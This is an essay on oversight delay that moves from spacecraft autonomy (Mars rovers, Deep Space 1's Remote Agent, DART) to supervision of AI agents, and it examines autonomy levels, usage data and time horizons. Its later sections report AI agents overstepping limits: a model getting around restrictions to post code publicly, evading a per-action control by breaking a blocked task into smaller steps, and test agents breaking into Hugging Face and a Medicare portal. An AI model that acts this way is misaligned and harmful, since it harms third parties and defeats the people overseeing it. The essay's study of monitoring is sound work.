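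Opportunity drove into a sand trap while following a path from Earth without using visual odometry to check its progress. More human control over the path wouldn't have helped, because people had already chosen it and misjudged the sand. A slip check on the rover could have stopped it much sooner. Spirit drove into another sand trap in 2009 and never got out. Cameras can measure the shape of the ground quite well but not its softness, which people can't judge from the same pictures either.

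Perseverance now uses visual odometry for more than 99 per cent of the distance it drives, and it still gets stuck, though less seriously. In September and October 2024, it tried to climb a sandy slope of 15 to 20 degrees at the crater's rim. (Maimone and colleagues give the year as 2025, which doesn't fit their sol numbers.) The team had expected an easy climb because the ground looked like sand that rovers had crossed before. Several drives ended in faults, even after planners had raised the slip limit. The software prevented a worse problem by stopping the rover, but people had to find a way up. They spotted rocks poking out on the northern side and tried driving backwards and across the slope until the rover reached firmer ground.

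The checks can also fail. Visual odometry needs features to track, and in late 2024 Perseverance crossed 75 metres of ground that had so few visible features that its software often found none. This stretch produced 34 failures, or 42 per cent of the mission's visual odometry failures up to December 2025. The overall success rate was still 99.83 per cent, which implies nearly 50,000 checks, or slightly more than one per metre. On two sols the failures ended the drive early, though the rover had probably been moving normally.

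For the next drive, planners switched off the usual protection and required only one successful check every 20 metres. They deliberately accepted some risk of getting stuck as Opportunity had. They thought this was safe because the ground had proved firm and the design specifications indicated that the rover could free itself even if its wheels turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. After 26 metres the ground became more varied and the checks worked again.

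A limit that is too cautious can make autonomy useless. When Perseverance landed, AutoNav was restricted to slopes of 16 degrees or less, a limit based on tests of a Curiosity replica in pure sand. This worked on the crater floor. But for about two months in spring 2024, steeper slopes and denser rocks prevented AutoNav from driving at all, and people had to plan every path. The team adjusted the limits after running many simulated drives, and the rover then climbed slopes of more than 20 degrees autonomously.

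Longer drives create another problem, because small errors in the rover's estimate of its position add up. With an error of 1 per cent, the estimate would be off by ten metres after a kilometre, and the rover's keep-out zones would be in the wrong places. Perseverance can now correct this estimate by comparing its pictures with a map made from orbit. It does the calculation on a fast commercial processor originally included to support the mission's helicopter. The processor isn't protected against radiation, and at least 46 of its memory cells have become unreliable.

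JPL wrote software to avoid the bad cells and has the processor repeat the calculation. The rover accepts a position only if two results agree to within about ten centimetres. On 2 February 2026 the first attempt failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave the same answer, and the rover updated its position. Repeating the calculation guards against random memory errors but wouldn't catch a mistake in the map, which would affect both results.

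### What people still decide

People choose where the rover goes, which samples to take, and how much tilt and slip to allow. They also decide when to override a protection, as they did on the featureless ground, and which new software to trust. When Perseverance received a driving update in August 2025, the team kept some of its features off because they hadn't finished testing them. The test rover on Earth had been missing some wheel motors, which engineers had removed for a separate endurance test.

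The team also distinguishes between the risk of a fault and the risk of damage. In July 2025 scientists wanted to grind a patch on a small rock, and engineers expected the rock to rotate under the drill. They concluded that this might stop the work but wouldn't harm the rover, and went ahead. The rock began to creep sideways, and the arm stopped when it lost pressure against the rock. By then the patch was deep enough for the scientists to use.

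## Spacecraft that acted without waiting

A Mars rover that can't find a safe path stops, and people on Earth look into it the next day. Two NASA experiments tried to avoid this wait. In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent planned and carried out the work of Deep Space 1, a probe far from Earth. It got stuck partway through its tests, but people worked out why, and it finished them three days later. In April 2005, a spacecraft called DART (not the 2022 asteroid probe of the same name) was supposed to approach a satellite in Earth orbit but ran into it. DART was far closer to its operators than Deep Space 1, but they had no way to send it a command.

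### From a goal to commands

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies. It was nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth when the Remote Agent test began. A radio signal takes over 13 minutes to make the round trip at that distance, according to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, kept by the mission's chief engineer.

Spacecraft normally follow long lists of timed commands that a large team on the ground has written and checked. Remote Agent received goals and worked out the commands itself, which is supervisory control in which each instruction covers many commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes its three main parts. A planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks, an executive turned the tasks into commands, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone checked whether the commands had worked.

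For the flight, the team gave it just two goals: to spend an hour a day determining the spacecraft's orbit, and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The first goal became actions like this:

1. The planner's model of the spacecraft specifies that finding the orbit requires pictures of certain asteroids, so the planner queries the navigation software for a list of them.
2. It schedules a picture-taking task. If there isn't time for every asteroid, it drops the less important ones.
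3. The camera has to point at each asteroid, so the planner adds the necessary turns. It also has to obey rules such as not taking pictures while the engine is thrusting.
4. When tasks clash, the planner goes back on its latest choices and tries others until everything fits.
5. The executive breaks each task into commands, for example to take several pictures while checking that the camera stays on.
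6. Livingstone predicts what the sensors should read after each command and compares this with what they do read.

The spacecraft's slow processor took 50 to 90 minutes to make a plan, long enough for a message to go to Earth and back about four to seven times. The planner saved time because people would have taken longer to write a plan, not because it avoided the signal delay. Pandu Nayak, a deputy manager of the project, said in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) that the ground team would have needed days.

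### Finding the fault

Livingstone's model described how each part behaves when it works and under various kinds of failure. After an unexpected reading, the program searched for the most likely combination of working and failed parts that would produce all the readings. Suppose the executive turns the camera on and a sensor on the switch still reads "off", but the usual current is flowing to the camera. A broken sensor would explain both readings, while a stuck switch would not explain the current.

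The program could sometimes solve a problem without identifying the broken part. If the spacecraft turned wrongly because one of two thruster valves had stuck closed, switching to a different set of thrusters would work whichever valve had stuck.

The executive tried simple repairs first, such as resetting a device or repeating a command, while the plan continued. If these failed, it discarded the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requested a new plan that allowed for the damage. According to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, if the problem was too serious for a new plan to handle, the software waited for help from Earth.

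The team couldn't count on anything breaking during the test, so it fed Remote Agent false sensor readings to simulate four faults. In the first, the camera appeared not to switch off, and the planner made a new plan with the camera left on. Later, Remote Agent reset an electronics unit that had apparently failed, recognized that a bad reading came from a faulty sensor, and switched thrusters when a valve seemed stuck. The team had included all these kinds of fault in the models, so the test provides little evidence of how the software would have handled a fault that nobody had thought of.

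### The engine that stayed on

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes a "safety net" that made the mission's managers more willing to try the experiment. Either ground controllers or the spacecraft's ordinary fault-protection software could shut Remote Agent off completely with a single command.

The team had meant to begin with an easier 12-hour trial, using a plan made on the ground. But an unrelated fault on the spacecraft used up much of the available time, and the managers agreed to go straight to the two-day test. It started at 11:04 a.m. California time on Monday 17 May.

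The team's first worry came within hours, when telemetry, the reports that a spacecraft sends back, showed the planner trying and abandoning many more options than it had in a rehearsal the day before. The team eventually found that the spacecraft's list of asteroids differed from the one on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem, and its plan was fine. Bernard and colleagues admit that their own discomfort mirrored the objections of autonomy's critics. The episode is also a small case of Bainbridge's problem, since people watching a program search through options can't easily tell an unfamiliar but sensible search from a broken one.

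Around seven on Tuesday morning, the team realized that Remote Agent hadn't switched off the ion engine when it should have. The program was still running and reporting, but it had stopped carrying out its plan. The spacecraft seemed to be in no danger, so the team left the program running and sent its executive simple commands to get more information. They stopped the experiment that afternoon, 29 hours after it had started. By then it had met about 70 per cent of its objectives.

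JPL's press release gives the software much of the credit for the diagnosis, saying it provided all the clues. But the technical reports describe people reading telemetry, sending queries and finding the mistake in the code by late afternoon. Remote Agent helped mainly because its designers had made it report nearly every message between its parts, so the team could immediately rule out several explanations, including a single lost command.

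Overnight, the team wrote a correction and designed a six-hour test to cover the remaining objectives. The managers accepted the test but refused to send the correction because it needed more testing. They judged the fault unlikely to recur in six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did. On Friday, a different problem occurred when a message about the engine's state got lost, so Remote Agent's record of the engine no longer matched its actual state. Remote Agent stopped the engine's start-up sequence, completed the other tasks, and met the remaining objectives.

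### Why the tests had missed it

The executive ran several tasks at once, and two of them had to exchange messages. Each would check whether a new message had arrived and, if not, go to sleep until the next one. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how this can go wrong:

1. Task A checks for messages and finds none.
2. Before A has gone to sleep, task B sends it a message, then waits for a reply.
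3. A goes to sleep, having missed the message.
4. A is now waiting for B, and B is waiting for A.

Programmers call this a deadlock. They can prevent it by making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

The gap between the two steps was so short that the fault never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth. That record would suggest a failure rate below about one in a thousand in flight only if conditions there were the same. The order in which tasks run depends on small details of timing that testers don't control and that can differ between a test computer and a spacecraft, so more runs on the ground might never have produced the fault.

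The team had been careful, and its testing had caught a great many errors. Nayak and colleagues report finding over 800 bugs in six months, Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports in two years, and Havelund and colleagues put the number of bugs at 100 to 200 in 18 months. The sources evidently counted different things.

The planner might have to make a new plan at any second of the two-day test, which gives 172,800 possible starting times. The team identified 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change, and tested 88 starting times at or around them. These tests revealed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail to find a plan in time from about 0.5 per cent of starting times, roughly 14 minutes in total, so the team prepared for that too. But the method works only if someone knows which moments are risky, and nobody had identified the gap in the executive.

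Model checking is better at finding this kind of fault. A model checker takes a simplified version of a program and explores every order in which its tasks could run, even very unlikely ones. In 1997 Havelund's group had used one on part of the executive, reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. They found five errors, one of which had exactly the same form as the fault that later occurred in flight. That error was in a different part of the code, and programmers wrote the part that failed in flight only after the check had ended. The group was trying out the method and had neither the task nor the resources to check all the code.

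After the failure, the same group took the code on a Friday, without being told where the error was, and used their model checker to demonstrate the deadlock by Sunday morning. However, they knew that the failure involved messages between the planner and the executive. Some members also recognized the pattern from 1997 while reading the code, so the model checker confirmed what they already suspected. The earlier check is stronger evidence for the value of model checking because it found errors that the programmers believed testing would have missed, though building the model took about 12 person-weeks.

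### How DART hit its target

DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) was meant to find MUBLCOM, an old military communications satellite, and manoeuvre close to it during a 24-hour mission. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* traces the mission's failure to a chain of errors, each of which would have been harmless on its own.

The chain started in the navigation software. This kind of program predicts where the spacecraft should be, compares the prediction with a measurement, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement:

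new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is another gain, this time between 0 and 1. A low value smooths out noisy measurements but is slow to correct a bad prediction. Suppose a simple program updates its position once a second and uses a speed that is wrong by 0.6 metres a second. Every second adds 0.6 metres of error, and every correction removes a fraction K of the total. The error levels off at

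0.6 × (1 − K) / K metres

The error reaches 5.4 metres with a gain of 0.1 and 59 metres with a gain of 0.01. If the program restarts its calculation whenever the error reaches 30 metres, it never restarts with the higher gain, but it restarts after about 70 seconds with the lower one. If the restart uses the same wrong speed, the cycle repeats forever.

DART's software was more complicated, but it got into a cycle of this kind. One of its GPS receivers gave a speed that was off by about 0.6 metres a second. Whenever the estimate and the measurements disagreed too much, the software reset itself using that speed, which happened about every three minutes throughout the mission. Engineers had lowered the gain shortly before launch, and investigators found from pre-flight test data that the original gain would have broken the cycle.

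The team already knew about the receiver's error, but nobody corrected it because most of them thought the software didn't use the receiver's speed measurement. The simulated receiver in the pre-flight tests measured speed perfectly. A model checker that relied on the same perfect receiver would probably not have helped.

The wrong figures made DART fire its thrusters constantly to correct errors in its path that were partly imaginary. This used fuel much faster than planned and left the spacecraft slightly off course when it should have begun measuring its distance to the satellite with a laser sensor. The software would start this measurement only if DART flew through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. The requirement was a bad design even without the other faults, because the spacecraft needed accurate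 navigation before it could use its most accurate sensor.

The laser sensor gave DART the direction to the MUBLCOM satellite with increasing accuracy, so DART steered straight at it without a reliable measurement of how far away it was.

| Quantity | Onboard figure | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at impact | 130 m | 0 m |
| Speed at impact | moving away at 0.3 m/s | approaching at 1.5 m/s |
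| Fuel about four minutes later | at the lower limit | about 30% left |

DART's collision avoidance system switched on 1 minute and 23 seconds before the impact. If the spacecraft was already closing at 1.5 metres a second, it was still about 125 metres away, apparently far enough to steer aside. The system couldn't respond correctly because it used the same navigation data as the rest of the software. The investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have a separate sensor for avoiding collisions.

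DART then detected that it was low on fuel and left for its disposal orbit as programmed. The satellite, apparently not badly damaged, restarted automatically and resumed operating. DART had met none of its 14 requirements for flying near the satellite.

### Acting alone and being out of reach

Operators noticed problems with DART's navigation during the first eight hours of the mission, and the collision came just under 11 hours in, which left about three hours to respond. That was enough time to exchange a dozen messages even over a link as slow as Deep Space 1's, but DART could not receive commands. NASA explains that DART's designers considered this "philosophically consistent" with demonstrating autonomy.

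Demonstrating autonomy was a poor reason to build DART without a command receiver. An unaided rendezvous would have been just as impressive if the spacecraft had carried a receiver that nobody used. Remote Agent's test was a convincing demonstration of autonomy even though people could have taken over whenever they were in contact.

A command link might not have saved DART, however. The operators could see that it was using too much fuel, but they didn't know at the time that it had hit anything, so a last-minute rescue was unlikely. They would have had to act on the early signs by ordering it to back away while they investigated. That seems a natural response to a spacecraft navigating badly as it prepares to approach a satellite, but they might not have given that order.

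Controllers on Earth could shut off Deep Space 1's Remote Agent, and so could the spacecraft's ordinary fault-protection software. The software's ability to do this mattered because Deep Space 1 couldn't communicate with Earth while it was turned to photograph asteroids. DART's collision-avoidance system was supposed to provide similar protection, but it depended on the spacecraft's navigation and failed along with it.

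The comparison is somewhat unfair to DART, because Remote Agent had an easier task. Deep Space 1 was cruising through empty space, and its ion engine was so weak that a few extra hours of thrust did no serious harm. Operators can interrupt a mistake usefully only if their command arrives before the damage is done. If the same deadlock had left a thruster firing a hundred metres from a satellite, people 13 minutes away by radio could not have stopped the collision.

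The two teams also treated late changes differently. In the last months before its flight, the Remote Agent team put every proposed change to a board, which rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten. The board often chose to restrict the test to avoid a known bug rather than fly code that nobody had tested thoroughly. The DART team changed the gain close to launch and, under schedule pressure, did not test the change on the flight hardware and software.

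The managers of Deep Space 1 could reasonably fly with a known fault for six hours because they could watch the program and switch it off. A spacecraft that people can't correct after launch needs more testing than one they can, but DART got less. This was partly because it had begun as a low-cost, risky experiment, and the standards didn't rise as it became more important to NASA. *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft’s Failure, Chief Investigator Says* reports that Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, stressed that there was no single cause and blamed both the navigation errors and missteps by the design teams.

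### When stopping to ask is fatal

Both spacecraft could have waited. Deep Space 1 could drift in its standby state for hours, and DART's flight plan already included points where it would hold its position behind the satellite. DART did not have to finish the approach, although moving farther away before waiting would have been wiser because its navigation was faulty.

A spacecraft landing on Mars cannot stop and wait for instructions. It enters the atmosphere at around 20,000 kilometres an hour and reaches the ground about seven minutes later. When Perseverance landed in February 2021, a signal took about 11 minutes to reach Earth, so the rover had been on the ground for about four minutes when controllers learned that it had entered the atmosphere. If it had responded to a fault by halting its program and asking for help, it would have crashed before the request reached Earth.

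Engineers have to decide in advance how such a spacecraft will carry on after each failure they can foresee. Bernard and colleagues give the example of Cassini's entry into orbit around Saturn, another manoeuvre that could not wait. Engineers designed such sequences to continue through many faults, but the analysis was so expensive that they did it only for the most critical parts of a mission. At other times, a spacecraft usually went into a safe state after a fault and stayed there until people had dealt with the fault.

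Remote Agent was partly an attempt to make this ability to carry on cheap enough to use more widely. But its planner needed 50 minutes or more, which was too slow for a seven-minute landing. Bernard and colleagues thought the executive and Livingstone were better suited to critical phases, and that engineers might use the planner beforehand to help design the sequences for them. People would then have time to examine a plan, and reject it if necessary, before the spacecraft reached the point where it could no longer stop.

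## AI agents whose supervisors answer late

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, for example by searching the web, running code or sending messages. A supervisor's stop command usually reaches the agent over the internet in a fraction of a second, so there is almost no signal delay of the kind that kept people from correcting Deep Space 1 or a Mars rover. The delay comes from the people, who have to notice that the agent has done something wrong, work out what it means and decide what to do. This takes seconds if someone is watching the screen, and can take months if nobody looks at the records.

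Oversight delay is the time between an agent's action and the moment a person can correct it. The faster the agent acts, the more it does during the delay, just as a faster rover travels farther before a correction reaches it. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 180 actions while its supervisor is in a fifteen-minute meeting.

### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to work without its user. Autonomy is therefore the developers' choice, separate from how capable the agent is and what its tools allow it to do. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy, while one with many powerful tools that keeps asking for feedback has less.

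They describe five levels, each named after the user's role, and apply them all to one request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy:

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarizes on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it; they divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
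| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks for advice; the user can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or reaches a step that needs permission |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its log or switch it off |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) presents a method for rating the risk of agents that organizations build for themselves. It adopts these levels and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale.

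### Four ways to supervise

In the most cautious arrangement, a person approves each action. The agent proposes a step, such as deleting a file, and waits. If the person allows it, the agent acts, reads the result, and proposes the next step. This is closest to level 1, although the agent may do more of the planning than a level 1 agent would.

At levels 2 and 3, the agent lists what it intends to do, and the user approves this plan before the agent starts. At level 2 the user edits the plan directly, while at level 3 the user asks for changes and the agent writes a new version. The agent then works through the plan and asks the user questions along the way.

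At level 4, the user decides in advance which actions need permission, such as anything that involves logging in. The agent takes all other actions without asking. It may still show its plan, but it doesn't wait for comments.

At level 5, the supervisor reviews the work afterwards. The agent finishes the job and leaves a log, and the supervisor's only control during the run is an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a better case for using these agents in a closed environment where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world, or where people would only introduce mistakes.

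The waiting formula from the MIT experiments shows why people move down this list. Suppose a job consists of 60 actions of five seconds each, or five minutes of work, and that the agent waits for a person at each approval:

| Arrangement | Waits | Total if answers take 10 seconds | Total if answers take 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 60 | 15 min | 15 h 5 min |
| Approve the plan | 1 | 5 min 10 s | 20 min |
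| Approve three listed actions | 3 | 5 min 30 s | 50 min |
| Review afterwards | 0 | 5 min | 5 min |

Approving every action is practical only for a supervisor who is at the screen. Requiring fewer approvals reduces the waiting, but it also gives the supervisor fewer chances to catch a mistake. A plan that includes "download the spending figures" doesn't show what the agent will do if the website refuses the download. A list of permissions works only if somebody has worked out in advance which actions matter, and Feng and colleagues point out that an agent told to ask before "consequential" actions may not recognize them.

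Asking more often is no guarantee either, because people who approve a long series of harmless actions may stop reading them. Feng and colleagues call this "meaningless rubber stamping" and worry that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit it. They also argue that a level 4 agent that needs only a simple click to do something dangerous is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no approval.

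Whether late review is good enough depends largely on what the agent can do in the meantime. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which designers decide, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself and on what undoing it would take in practice. A user can throw away a bad draft the next morning but can't take back an email sent to a customer, even if someone approved it.

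Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find that level, testers would have the agent work alone, then gradually add help until it succeeded. This would measure how much help the agent needs to finish a task but not how much people need to restrain it, so an agent that finished every task by breaking rules would be rated level 5. The test also fits poorly with their argument that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability.

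### How people supervise a coding agent

The best evidence on what users do comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but could see only individual actions by the customers' agents.

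Anthropic measured unattended work by the length of a "turn", which starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The minimum length of the longest 0.1% of turns rose from 25 minutes or slightly less in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell slightly.

The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests it came partly from users trusting the agent with more. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

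Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but by watching for trouble instead of approving each step. This is plausible, but the figures don't show it directly. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder work that needs more input. Only 32 per cent of interruptions in its sample supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32 per cent share holds for experienced users, they interrupted to correct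 or inform the agent in about 3 per cent of turns. The figures also don't show how long a mistake had gone on before the user stepped in, which would be the most useful thing to know about oversight delay.

The agent's own questions are another check. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 per cent of stops. When an agent stops to ask, a late answer wastes time but does no further damage. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

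People seemed to be involved in 87 per cent of tool calls by customers' agents on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on complex ones. This fits the waiting formula, because complex tasks have more steps to approve, though a cautious designer might choose the reverse. Overall, 73 per cent of calls appeared to have some human involvement. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

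Only 0.8 per cent of the actions in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. A job of 60 actions would have a 38 per cent chance of including at least one if they were spread evenly, but they surely aren't, since nearly half of all the actions were for software work, where people can usually test and reverse a change.

Anthropic uses its findings to argue against rules that would make people approve every action. The data show that many users stop approving every action when they can, but not that what replaces this is equally safe, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. The evidence comes from one company's customers, mostly programmers, whose work is unusually easy to check. Programmers may also give their agents a lot of attention. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 found that Claude Code use averaged 20 hours a week.

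### How much work fits between looks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how difficult a job an agent can finish alone. Its "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is 12 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

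The newer figure is little more than a lower bound. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks because too few of them are long. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. The estimates also depend on statistical assumptions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that capping task length at eight hours would by itself lower the 50% estimates by 10 to 15 per cent.

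The estimates apply mainly to software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves operating a computer by sight. If the same ratio held for an agent with a 12-hour horizon, its horizon for such work would be 7 to 18 minutes.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the agent runs. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might do 12 hours of human work in two or three. A supervisor who checks in after a few hours could find a day and a half of work to review. At the 50% horizon, the agent will have failed about half the time, averaged across tasks. On tasks near its horizon, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so retrying often wouldn't help.

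METR estimated that an older model could finish half of the test tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic compares that estimate with its own figure of about 42 minutes for the longest agent turns and concludes that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them, though it admits that the two figures aren't directly comparable. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in an hour, which removes most of the gap. Finishing half of the tasks in a test is also a low standard for leaving an agent alone with something valuable.

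### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes trouble the company had in the first half of that year during long runs of a model that could work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it.

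In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It spent an hour getting around the restrictions that should have prevented this, which would have given a supervisor watching closely time to intervene. OpenAI closed the public entry soon afterward, but that was too late to keep the method private. Other contestants had already seen it, and several record-setting entries went on to use it.

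OpenAI's safety controls had mostly checked one action at a time, blocking some and asking the user about others. In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a control blocked this, the model continued in smaller steps that the control didn't detect. Each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result. Asking for approval more often would not have solved this, because the person would have seen the same harmless-looking steps.

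OpenAI paused the staff's access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, which it had found to be a weakness, and gave users a clearer view of what the model had done. The main addition was a second automatic system that monitors the whole sequence of actions:

1. The monitor reviews the run as it develops, including the earlier steps.
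2. It looks for signs that the model is getting around a limit set by the user or by OpenAI.
3. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user.
4. The user examines the run and decides whether the model may continue.

This leaves the decision with a person but no longer relies on that person to notice the problem. Because the model waits for an answer, a slow one only delays the work. False alarms also cause delays. OpenAI says its first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

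Before restoring limited access, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. That rating seems generous, since the command did no harm only because it happened to time out before running.

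OpenAI gives no numbers for this trial. It reports seeing no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. That is an encouraging start, but the company was judging its own system, and any evasion the monitor failed to recognize would have gone unreported. The account came out on the same day that OpenAI traced a much more serious incident to its own agents.

### Nine days to trace an attack

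In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to their test. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Agents gain control of an internal server, and a monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff trace the activity to the test and advise that they don't need to stop it |
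| 4–5 July | The server fails, causing a second alert | Staff find the intrusion and take the server offline the same day |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents reach the public internet the next day | OpenAI does not stop them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops the attack |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack has affected its data |
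| 19 July | A third alert at OpenAI | Staff investigate |
| 20 July | Staff find evidence linking the agents to the attack | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and stops the tests |

OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible nine days after the attack began. Staff then stopped the tests almost immediately. An off-switch had been available the whole time, but nobody knew there was a reason to use it. The victim had meanwhile ended the attack without knowing where it came from.

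The alert of 27 June is more troubling than the nine days, because it came two weeks before the break-in. The oversight delay, as defined here, was then about a day, because people had noticed the activity, traced it to the right test and could have stopped it. They decided they didn't need to. In late May, an internal team had also seen agents using the internet without permission. After the second alert, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing within two days, and the agents found another way out. Staff had treated the episode as a server fault, but it was also a sign of what the agents would do. OpenAI says its leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp how significant it was that the agents were communicating with one another, and that with hindsight some early signals could have led to a faster response.

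Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* gives the impression that OpenAI held back bad news. OpenAI says it passed on the news the day it made the connection. There is little independent evidence either way. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research for an outside analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the request covered only 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but none of the three alerts.

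OpenAI was not using the monitoring it had built for its long-running model. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had left its deployment safeguards off because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them. When it later ran its automatic reviewer on some of the recorded runs, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. Even a few flags on 11 July could have saved days, though a reviewer that does well on a known incident might do worse on a new one. OpenAI had a reason to stop the safeguards from blocking the agents during the test, but much less reason to go without a monitor that could alert a person.

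### Eighty-eight days to close a portal

OpenAI found the next incident only because it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face attack. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), one of its agents was researching public spending on medicine when it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal had denied the agent access to some information and that the agent found a way around the restriction. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the Australian government described the impact as relatively minor.

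Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. In Australian time, the delay breaks down like this:

| Stage | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers the access | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI reports it | to 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | at least 29 days |
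| Government staff read the email | to 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 35½ hours |
| Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | to 15 September, 6 p.m. | just over 4 days |

The agent's visit happened between about four and five in the morning, and only someone watching at the time could have cut it short. The long delay mattered because the weakness stayed open for 88 days, and someone with worse intentions could have used it.

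Discovery took the longest. OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs, more than anyone could read, so records like these are useful only if software can pick out the few that matter. OpenAI might never have found this one if the Hugging Face attack had not prompted the review.

The month between finding the access and reporting it is harder to excuse. By then the company knew what had happened, and it still sent its message to a public address for security tips. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checked that inbox once a day. Its staff then needed a weekend and two working days to confirm that the weakness was real. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. The agency's slowness added less than a week, but it shows that someone must also be ready to act on an alert.

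OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company would now notify affected organizations immediately, even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would monitor new models more closely during training. Kwon supported mandatory reporting of breaches. Information Age reports that the incident has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

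Immediate notification would have removed at least 29 of the 88 days. Shortening the earlier delay would require monitoring the agent while it runs. To stop a visit that lasted about an hour, the monitor would have to pause the agent without waiting for a person to read the alert.

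## What the cases share and how far they apply to AI agents

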